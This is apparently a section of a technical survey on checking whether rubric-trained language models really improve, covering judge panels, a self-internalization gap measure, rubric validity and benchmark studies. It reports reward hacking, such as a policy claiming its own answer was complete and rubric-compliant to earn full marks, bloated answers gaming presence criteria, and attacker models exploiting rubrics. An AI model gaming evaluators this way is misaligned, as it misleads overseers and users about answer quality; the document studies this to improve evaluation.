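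### When agreement between judges is independent evidence

Agreement supports a good result only to the extent that the judges would have disagreed, or rejected the answer, if it had been bad. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

After training, Zhou's three-family panel unanimously accepted about 64% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is only 1.16, so a unanimous pass raises the probability that an answer is correct from 20% to about 23%. A pass from the judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution raises it to 96%.

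Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting brought little gain for this reason, and that a model that allowed for the correlation predicted the accuracy of the vote much better than one that assumed independence. A standard formula shows the size of the effect. If every pair of $n$ judges has the same correlation $\rho$, averaging their verdicts reduces error about as much as averaging

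$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. The correlations among Zhou's judges on wrong answers were between 0.29 and 0.38. With $\rho=1/3$, three judges are worth 1.8 independent ones and ten are worth 2.5. No number of such judges is worth more than three.

The correlation also has to be measured on the trained policy's answers, because training can create errors that the judges did not previously share. After Zhou's training, all three judges accepted the policy's wrong answer on 255 questions where they had not all done so before. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. A panel that looked reliable on the untrained model's answers could therefore fail on the trained model's.

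Putting the panel into the training reward does not solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge left out of training rose from 56% to 85%. The panel could no longer serve as an outside check, and the Qwen judge had become much less useful as one.

For open-ended tasks, a developer can ask experts to review a random sample of the trained policy's answers that every judge passed, without showing them the judges' verdicts. If the experts find no serious fault in 100 such answers, the rate of serious faults among all the answers that every judge passed is probably below about 3%. If they reject 30, the judges' agreement mostly reflects what the judges have in common.

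## Measuring absorption from the policy's own probabilities

To avoid the cost of a panel, Mahmoud and colleagues developed a measure that uses no judge. It compares how the policy writes when the rubric is in its context and when it isn't. If training has taught the policy what the rubrics ask for, adding a rubric should change its answers less. They call the remaining difference the *self-internalization gap*.

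### Computing the gap

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can score any text, including text it wrote under other instructions. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so 0 means certainty and more negative scores mean less likely text. The procedure has four steps.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, with an instruction to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them.
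2. Sample ten answers to each of 300 evaluation questions.
3. Compute each answer's average log-probability per token twice, once with the rubric in the context and once with only the user's message.
4. Subtract the score with the rubric from the score without it, and average over all 3,000 answers.

In symbols,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right],$$

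where $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th of $K$ answers to question $i$, $N$ is the number of questions, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ are the scores without and with the rubric.

Suppose, with invented values, that the answers average −1.10 without the rubric and −0.80 with it. The gap is −0.30, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as probable ($e^{0.30}$). In the headache example, much of the difference might come from a few words the rubric names, such as "fever" and "confusion". If the policy learns to mention them without being shown the rubric, the score without the rubric rises towards −0.80 and the gap shrinks towards zero.

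The gap is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\left[\log P(o)-\log Q(o)\right].$$

If $P$ is the policy's distribution of answers with the rubric and $Q$ is its distribution without, then $-\Delta$ is a sampled, per-token version of the KL divergence. Because KL divergence is never negative, Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that $\Delta$ is at most zero on average. That is strictly true only for whole answers. When each answer's total is divided by its length, a short answer that the rubric makes less likely can outweigh a long one that it makes more likely, so values very close to zero deserve some caution. The estimate is also noisy because it uses only the sampled tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*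 (2025) reduces this noise by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position.

The invented gap is realistic in size. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) measured a per-token divergence of 0.373 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which Mahmoud and colleagues started their main runs. The 0.373 was measured on answers written without the rubric, so it is not quite the same quantity as the invented gap.

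### How well the gap tracked the panel

In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the reference panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 across checkpoints. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed until partway through training, then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing to the last checkpoint. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or just before the end.

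The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly. With the strong judge, even the training judge's own score tracked the panel's. The two runs with the weak judge are more informative, because the training judge's score kept rising while the gap and the panel's score stalled.

The 100-step figure is also fairly generous. The medical run with the weak judge lasted 475 steps, so a step chosen at random had a more than 40% chance of falling within 100 steps of the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues place that peak at step 250, but the panel's score was 0.3789 there and 0.3792 at step 350, so the peak's exact position means little.

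A developer who stopped training when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, on a 100-point scale, for medical policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with the weak judge. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was clearly the better guide to when to stop, but the choice made only a modest difference because the panel's scores fell only slightly after their peak. Each configuration was trained only once.

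### Length and decay

Longer answers may contain more routine text that the policy can predict easily with or without a rubric, which would shrink a per-token gap. With the weak judge, answers grew by a factor of 4.1 in medicine and 2.4 in science. With the strong judge, they grew by 2.8 and 1.6. Since answers grew more in both subjects with the weak judge, where the gap stalled, length can't explain the difference between the judges. It may still have helped close the gap within each run, which could be tested by comparing answers of similar length.

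A second worry is that the gap can close from either side, as these invented values show.

| | Without rubric | With rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.10 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Policy learns what the rubrics ask for | −0.95 | −0.80 | −0.15 |
| Policy gets worse at using a rubric | −1.10 | −0.95 | −0.15 |

To rule out the possibility in the last row, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade answers that ten checkpoints from each weak-judge run wrote with the rubric in context. The scores rose slightly, from 0.753 to 0.822 in medicine and from 0.653 to 0.688 in science, so the ability to answer with the rubric in context had not decayed. They did not repeat the check on the strong-judge runs, where they considered decay less likely.

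The same figures show that the policy had absorbed little. At step 250, the medical policy scored 0.379 without the rubric and 0.825 with it. The gap had shrunk only from 0.51 to 0.45 since the start of training.

### What a closing gap can mean

A closing gap suggests that the policy increasingly writes as if it had read the rubric, but reading a rubric doesn't guarantee a good answer. A policy given the headache rubric might name fever and confusion and leave the rest of its advice as poor as before. The panel's high scores for the rubric-conditioned answers don't rule this out, because the panel grades against the same rubric.

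*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of superficial use of a rubric. The researchers trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then continued with reinforcement learning. By step 600, 75.2% of the model's answers to science questions contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer's own correctness or structure. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model asserted that the derivation was complete, at least 7,000 words long and in line with the rubric, and the judge gave the answer full marks. When the researchers told the same judge to ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

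They suspect that some of the imitated answers contained such claims and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. They did not measure the self-internalization gap, but it will be small if a policy makes empty claims when it has the rubric and learns to make them without it.

The medical run with the strong judge supports the same conclusion. Its gap kept narrowing until the run ended, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers once the rubric was removed. A narrowing gap is therefore better evidence that a policy has absorbed the rubric than that its answers have improved.

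Even that interpretation needs a control, because the two contexts differ in more than the rubric. The system prompt that contains the rubric also tells the policy to be careful and to produce the best possible answer. The gap between the contexts may close partly because the policy has learned to write as though asked to try harder.

Experiments in mathematics show how much such a control can matter. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained a small model to match a frozen copy of itself that ran in reasoning mode. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points when the copy was also given a polished solution and by 2.4 when it was given only the correct answer. But accuracy also rose by 1.8 points when the copy was given neither, and by 1.7 when it was given the answer to a different problem, so much of the gain did not depend on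 the extra information.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) used a similar control and found a case where the content did matter. On problems the models had failed in screening, a worked solution in the context raised accuracy to between 41% and 64%, while a solution to a different problem left it below 2%. The equivalent control for the self-internalization gap would be a rubric written for another question.

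### Why runs have no common threshold

No single value of the gap, such as −0.10, can serve as proof that a policy has absorbed its rubrics, because the best attainable gap depends on how much of a rubric the policy could have guessed from the question.

Suppose half the rubrics for otherwise identical questions require an opening summary and half forbid one. A policy that can't see the rubric can do no better than open with a summary half the time. An answer conditioned on the rubric makes the right choice every time, so the policy's log-probability for that choice is lower by $\log 2$, or 0.69, however long it trains. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Self-Distilled RLVR* for a teacher that sees information hidden from the student. The divergence between the two is the sum of a part that training can remove and a part that it can't, which is the mutual information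 between the hidden text and the teacher's next token.

A gap of −0.15 may therefore be near the floor for one set of rubrics and far from it for another. Generic rubrics should have a lower floor than rubrics with many specific demands. The floor can also move within a run, because here the rubric-conditioned policy is changing too.

The size of the divergence also poorly predicts how much training helps. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, a worked solution raised the divergence almost twice as much on answers written in thinking mode as on answers written without it, yet training on the answers written without it produced the largest lasting gains. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared two judges' scores during rubric dropout. They looked for the point where the curves diverged and did not interpret the distance between them. The self-internalization gap is probably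 best used in the same way, to decide when to stop a training run.

If a model reasons before answering, the gap should be calculated on its final answer alone, because the reasoning may contain phrases such as "That covers criterion 1", which a policy that has not seen the rubric can hardly predict. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud et al., 2026) found explicit references to the rubric in 70–73% of the reasoning traces that two such models wrote with a medical rubric in context, despite an instruction to avoid them. Without a rubric, the figure was below 1%.

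### Training towards the rubric-conditioned policy

Rezaei and colleagues turned the same comparison into a training method. Given only the question, the policy writes one answer. A frozen copy of the original model, with the rubric in its prompt, then computes its probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. The method uses no judge, which saves about a million judge calls in the medical experiment.

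The table compares this method with ordinary rubric training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training questions came from the RubricHub collection, and GPT-5.4 graded all the answers against rubrics.

| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub, medicine | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| HealthBench | 23.5 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| RubricHub, science | 32.4 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
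| ResearchQA | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.2 |

Across four models, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, while GRPO raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues sensibly call this parity. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO scored 39.2 on RubricHub science, above self-distillation's best score of 35.9.

These results strengthen the case for the gap in one respect, because training directly reduced a closely related divergence and an outside judge's scores rose, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had only a correlation. The copy was frozen, so it could not have decayed.

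They also confirm that absorption is partial. Giving the untrained models the rubric raised their scores by 43 to 46 points in medicine and 31 to 35 in science. Self-distillation recovered about 20% of the increase in medicine and 11% in science. These percentages are rough because the gains from the rubric were scored by a more lenient judge, and on different questions, than the gains from self-distillation.

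Absorbing the rubric also did not make the answers more accurate. In an audit of HealthBench answers, GPT-5.4 judged 30.5% of factual claims false for the untrained model, 35.1% after self-distillation and 45.1% after GRPO. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Other studies report mixed results on how this kind of training compares with rubric rewards. Bablani and colleagues found it better on HealthBench for all three of their models, though their GRPO runs improved on the untrained model in only one case. In *OPD Before RL*, where a larger model supplied the probabilities, the training judge scored distillation lower than direct reinforcement learning. But distillation scored higher when GPT-4o-mini graded the science answers and had to quote evidence for each content criterion, with 0.705 against 0.651 for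 the larger of two Qwen models.

A developer who trains this way can no longer use the gap as an independent check. The training objective is to reduce the divergence, so a small gap shows mainly that the optimisation worked. *Self-Distilled RLVR* reports a failure in which a self-distilled model, trained on reasoning problems, began to cite a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt, and did so more often as training continued.

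### A proposed extension: changing the rubric in the context

The developer could also measure the gap before and after training with several paraphrased or reordered versions of each rubric, then compare how far it closed for each version. None of the studies above tests this proposal.

| Rubric in the context | Gap before | Gap after | Closed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
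| Certified paraphrase | −0.31 | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Criteria reordered | −0.30 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Rubric for another question | −0.50 | −0.38 | 0.12 |

If the gap closed by 0.15 with the original but only 0.04 with the paraphrase, the policy would have moved towards answers that one wording elicits. In the table, the paraphrase and the new order make almost no difference. But the last row shows that most of the closing also occurs with a rubric for another question, so the policy has probably learned a general style of answering rubrics and little about what each question requires.

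The developer must sample new answers for each version of the rubric. If the developer reuses the same answers, their score without a rubric stays the same, and the comparison shows only how the two wordings affect the policy's probabilities for those answers. Repeating the measurement with new answers under the original rubric would show how much of any difference is noise.

The test would still not directly measure how the rubric's wording affects the judge's scores. A policy may treat two wordings alike even when the judge gives different scores under each, so the extension would complement re-scoring with a paraphrased judge prompt but could not replace it.

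## What the checks cannot show when the judge's standard is untested

Suppose the headache rubric contained a medical error. Its heaviest criterion, worth five points, now rewards an answer that tells the user to take a painkiller and wait a day, rather than one that tells them to seek emergency care. The judge applies this criterion without mistakes, and the policy learns to give that advice.

| Check | Result for this policy |
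|---|---|
| Reorder the criteria or split the rubric | The gain stays |
| Paraphrase the rubric | The gain stays |
| Reverse the criterion | The verdict flips, as it should |
| Ask new questions in a new format | The policy gives the same kind of advice and scores well |
| Use another judge model with the same rubric | The gain stays |
| Measure the self-internalization gap | The gap has closed |

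The policy passes every check, and its advice could kill the user. The reasoning behind this result is general:

1. Each check looks for a part of the gain that comes from something other than the judge's standard, such as the rubric's wording or one judge model's mistakes.
2. If a policy has fully learned the standard, its gain has no such part, so it passes.
3. Both steps hold whether the standard is right or wrong.
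4. A pass is therefore no evidence that the standard is right.

The same point follows from the equation that splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. Let $S(y)$ be the score that answer $y$ would get from a judge that applied its standard perfectly. The bias then has two parts,

$$B(y)=\big[S(y)-r_{\text{true}}(y)\big]+\big[\bar J(y)-S(y)\big],$$

where $\bar J(y)$ is the judge's score with the noise averaged out. The first bracket is the error in the standard, and the second is the error in applying it. A paraphrase that preserves the rubric's meaning leaves $S$ unchanged, so the first bracket cancels out of the difference of gains $D$, just as true quality does. For the policy above $D$ is zero, and it would also be zero if the rubric were medically perfect.

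These checks, like JudgeSense, test invariance but not *validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to.

Only evidence based on a standard independent of the judge's can reveal the error. In this example, any doctor who read the answers would object at once, but errors in real standards are usually harder to spot.

### Rewarding good moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a model's moral judgement by rewarding it for arguing well. They assumed that a model that argues better will also judge better. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, and used the same network as the judge.

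1. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extracted moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. It encoded each dilemma in formal logic as a premise and two duties.
2. A logic solver checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. Each went into training under five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, which made 780 prompts.
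3. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing for a resolution within the assigned framework.
4. The judge compared all 28 pairs of answers twice, once in each order. Its prompt listed 15 dimensions of argument quality, such as whether the premises are believable and whether the argument answers likely objections. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
5. A statistical model turned the 56 verdicts into a strength $s_i$ for each answer. After a penalty for being longer than the group's average, the update favoured answers that did better than the average of the other seven.

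The statistical model gives the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ as

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j}},$$

where $\nu>1$ leaves room for ties. If two answers are equally strong and $\nu$ is 2, for example, each wins a third of the time and they tie in the remaining third.

Few training judges are compared with people as thoroughly as this one was. The researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had rated for quality, with 1,000 pairs on each of 15 topics. When the judge picked the same argument in both orders of presentation, it picked the crowd's favourite 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose, as one would hope, from 55.0% where the crowd had little preference to 93.3% where its preference was strongest. But the judge left a third of the pairs undecided, so it picked the crowd's favourite on only about 52% of all pairs and the other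 argument on 14%.

### What the reward selected

The researchers measured 101 features of the policy's answers to each prompt and compared the second pass through the data with the first. "Must" and "should" became more frequent by about one standard deviation. "Because" and "although" became rarer, and "thus" became more common. Sentences got shorter, and bullets and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. The answers read less like analysis and more like rulings, and the change was much the same under all five ethical frameworks.

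To find out whether the judge was responsible, they compared the eight answers within each group. For each feature, they fitted a line relating an answer's advantage to how much of the feature it had. The slope is the extra advantage associated with one standard deviation more of the feature. "Must" and "should" had the highest slope, at 0.12. Half of the features that changed consistently had a statistically significant slope, and 82% of those had moved in the rewarded direction.

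These slopes are correlations, so answers that used "must" more often may also have been better argued. The style probably didn't come from the novels, because a run on invented dilemmas reproduced most of the changes at nearly full strength. Some changes were not rewarded. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty, which compares answers only within each group of eight, so it can't restrain growth that the whole group shares.

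De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks not used in training. MoralChoice consists of choices between two actions, ELEPHANT contains posts from people seeking advice, and MORABLES consists of fables for which the policy must give the moral.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
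| Advice is indirect (ELEPHANT) | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates (ELEPHANT) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem (ELEPHANT) | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral from five options (MORABLES) | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy's verdicts depended on the order of the options half as often as before, but it sided with the narrator about as often, accepted users' framing more often and did worse on the fables. A developer who tested only reordering would have called this result a success.

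The last two changes are small, and the framing figures come from the model's assessment of its own answers. In the 31B model's assessment, the acceptance rate was about ten times as high (54.3% before training and 58.6% after), though both rates rose. Picking the expected moral of a fable also partly tests reading. The evidence that moral judgement failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that it got worse, and the same pattern appeared in two variant runs.

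Consistency was also easy to get without training. Four suitable worked examples in the prompt cut the untrained model's flips on the ambiguous scenarios to 2.1%. With them, the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. Similar examples for the advice posts raised its acceptance of users' framing to 29.0%.

### Why the comparison with people did not secure moral judgement

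The crowd workers had rated arguments, while the benchmarks tested judgement, and a person can argue very well from a false premise. This difference did not show in training, because each prompt presented the facts of a story as settled and required the policy to resolve the dilemma strictly within one framework. Questioning the premise would rarely have produced a better answer. In an advice post, by contrast, the premise is one party's account of a quarrel. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest to use. They have not tested this explanation.

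The comparison also used the wrong answers, because crowd workers rated human-written arguments and nobody rated the policy's own. On the human arguments, the judge's overall verdict agreed most often with its verdict on rhetoric. On the policy's answers, its overall verdict correlated least with its verdict on rhetoric (rank correlation 0.53) and most with its verdict on dialectic (0.94), which is how well an argument deals with objections and helps settle the issue. This particular change sounds like an improvement, but the comparison with people did not reveal it.

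The judge also changed during training, because it shared its weights with the policy. On the pairs it decided both before and after training, it still agreed with the crowd about 82% of the time. But the share of pairs it left undecided rose from 33.5% to 47.3%, mostly because its preference more often changed with the order of the two arguments. Over the same training, the network's moral verdicts became steadier.

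The judge's standard may not account for all of the loss on the fables. In the main run, the updates excluded the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. A variant that included the reasoning scored 2.1 points higher on the fables, but still below the untrained model.

### A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion

A rubric can also set a poor standard by leaving out important things, even if all its criteria are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this with the policy they had trained against the strong judge on medical questions. Their three-model panel compared the policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

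The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
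| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria in these rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

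During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the criteria about errors fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the second subtracts less than 0.2. Even a 10-percentage-point fall on the criteria about errors would have lowered the rubric score by less than one point.

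Answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy's answers to a prompt earned more credit for included content, they tended to contain more false claims, though not a larger share of them. That fits a policy that has learned to make more claims without each one being more likely to be false. Mahmoud and colleagues describe these results as correlations, and they did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, which would test the explanation directly.

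The rubric-free judges also applied a standard, which was set by their prompt. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and to treat conciseness as one of five dimensions. These instructions penalise what the training produced, so the 78.4% depends partly on them and does not show that doctors would prefer the untrained model as often.

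The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight went to errors and unwanted content. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. The panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it on a third of the prompts without a tie, compared with 70% in the main experiment. The HealthBench prompts also differed from those in the main experiment, so the better-balanced rubrics may not be the only reason.

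Training with a stronger judge reduced the fall in the rubric-free overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Asking experts about the answers that score highest

The expert review of answers that every judge passed can also test the standard itself. To do this, it should concentrate on the trained policy's highest-scoring answers, because training pushes the policy towards them and a wrong standard should show most clearly there. Without seeing the rubric, the experts should compare each of these answers with the untrained model's answer and name any serious fault. A fault that no criterion covers reveals a gap in the rubric.

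Agreement is usually reported as the share of identical verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), who evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that this figure overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart, because it is not corrected for chance. Suppose experts accept 90% of a policy's answers, and a judge passes 90% at random without reading them. The judge and the experts will still agree on 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

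Measuring a judge's accuracy on individual criteria is no substitute for testing the judge's standard. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-20B judged less accurately when it rated each criterion from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false. Yet policies trained on its ratings did better than those trained on its true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties. The reference labels for accuracy came from three other models, one of which also graded the trained policies. Both the accuracy scores and the policy grades take the criteria as given, so neither could reveal a bad rubric.

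An easier method relies on cases whose verdict is already known. Zhou's hidden anchor did this with mathematics problems, but a developer can make such cases for open-ended tasks by planting a fault in a good answer. If answer C in the original headache example also gave a dangerous dose of painkiller, its reward would still be 1.0, because no criterion concerns doses. The planted faults should be ones that the rubric doesn't mention, unlike those in the control answers used earlier to test a judge's discrimination.

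### Human-written rubrics

When a language model writes the rubrics, people can write their own for a sample of the questions and check whether both sets lead to the same verdicts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricBench* for 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference. They kept only difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators each wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria on which the two agreed.

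The table shows how often four judges chose the answer that people preferred. Only the source of the rubric changes.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, and some judges did worse because the pairs were chosen to mislead. All seven models tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The difference was largest on safety questions, where Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones, which specify when a model should refuse.

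Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. The best of five generation methods recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion, though some of those could still be reasonable.

In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to invent missing information, and paraphrasing the rubrics would not reveal the problem.

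Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing the rubric is now the main bottleneck. Their results support this for difficult pairs, but people produced both the human rubrics and the preferences those rubrics predict, so both may contain the same mistake. A judge can also misapply a good rubric. In one coding task, the judge marked an answer as failing the requirement for a complete replacement function but still chose it because its explanation was better.

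### Tasks with no honest definite answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about missing information. Its four-stage test uses a benchmark of 169 tasks in which a user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. Each task comes with a *certificate*, which lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim.

1. A model writes a rubric from the task and the evidence, without seeing the certificate.
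2. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. An oracle, which in the main experiments was the same model as the attacker (Claude Opus 5), checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. The rubric fails if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

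One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks for "0.0%" on prevention, mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of the rubrics failed, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 especially hard tasks, the lowest failure rate was 36%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced it to 22%. Rubrics written from the certificates never failed on these tasks, but the oracle used the same certificates, so that result was almost guaranteed.

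The failure rate depends heavily on the oracle, the model that checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle and kept the same set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash. Certificates can also be wrong. An early one, about vitamin D, accepted a confident "no" where the evidence was merely insufficient, and the researchers had to tighten it. The attacker reads the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't do, so these rates measure how exploitable a rubric is but don't predict how often a policy would find the exploit.

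Developers can use such tasks to check whether their rubrics accept "the evidence does not say" as an answer. The test set also needs some answerable tasks, because otherwise a rubric that always rewards refusal would look ideal. *ImpossibleRubrics* includes 48 answerable tasks.

### What goes into an evaluator can go into a system

Researchers who build search engines have argued for some time about whether language-model judges can replace people. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that these judges often agree with human assessors, which has led some to suggest that people may no longer be necessary.

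Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this agreement does not last. Researchers certify a judge on the systems available at the time, but developers then build the judge, or something like it, into new systems, and the judge begins to reward systems for sharing its preferences. The evaluation becomes circular, as it would if the relevant documents were defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 would then get a perfect score even though it is not a perfect search engine.

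*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a judge named UMBRELA ranked search systems much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Once the systems included judge components of their own, the correlation fell to 0.63. Among the top ten systems it was 0.38, so the judge was least reliable for the systems a developer would want to choose from.

Dietz's objection also applies to the usual remedies, because developers can train a system against a panel of judges, varied prompts or hidden labels just as they can against a single judge. Zhou's experiment supports this for panels, since training on the verdicts of three judges made all three easier to fool. Dietz adds that a judge can only distinguish systems on dimensions its own knowledge covers, so the best systems may look equal to it when they are not.

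Training on a judge can still produce real improvements. Dietz cites studies in which reranking search results with a judge also improved them according to human assessors. The objection is to using the same judge afterwards to measure the improvement.

The strongest form of the argument establishes only that a developer could train against a reference judge, not that anyone has. A panel kept out of training, like that of Mahmoud and colleagues, remains informative as long as it stays out. The argument also has little force where the evaluator measures the goal itself. Zhou's policy, for example, became more accurate when correct answers earned the reward, as intended. The problem arises when the evaluator measures something other than the goal, which is always a risk with open-ended answers.

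*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a short companion piece, describes human judgement as the one thing that developers can't embed as a reusable component. This is true of fresh judgements on new answers, but old judgements can be used as training data. Human-written answer keys can also leak or be guessed. Dietz and colleagues built a system, Crucible, that predicts which facts an evaluation will look for. For a question about lawsuits over a weedkiller, it exactly predicted one item on the human-written key, how much a court ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. A system that had the key, or could predict it reliably, could get a nearly perfect score. Held-out evidence therefore needs to be renewed with new questions and new human judgements of the current policy's answers.

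### When experts disagree

All these tests assume that competent people would recognise a good answer, but sometimes they disagree about what a good answer is. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also compared their 31B judge with three experts on argument quality. Its rank correlations with them were between 0.45 and 0.47, within the range of the experts' correlations with each other (0.43 to 0.55). If there were no ties, correlations in the experts' range would mean that two experts put only 71% to 77% of pairs in the same order. A judge can match that level of agreement by holding a compromise view that none of the experts would defend, so the result doesn't establish human-level judging.

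If experts disagree about a fact or read a criterion differently, the developer can look for better evidence or rewrite the criterion. *RubricBench* avoids disagreements that these steps can't resolve by keeping only agreed criteria, which is sensible for a benchmark but leaves the disputed part of the standard untested.

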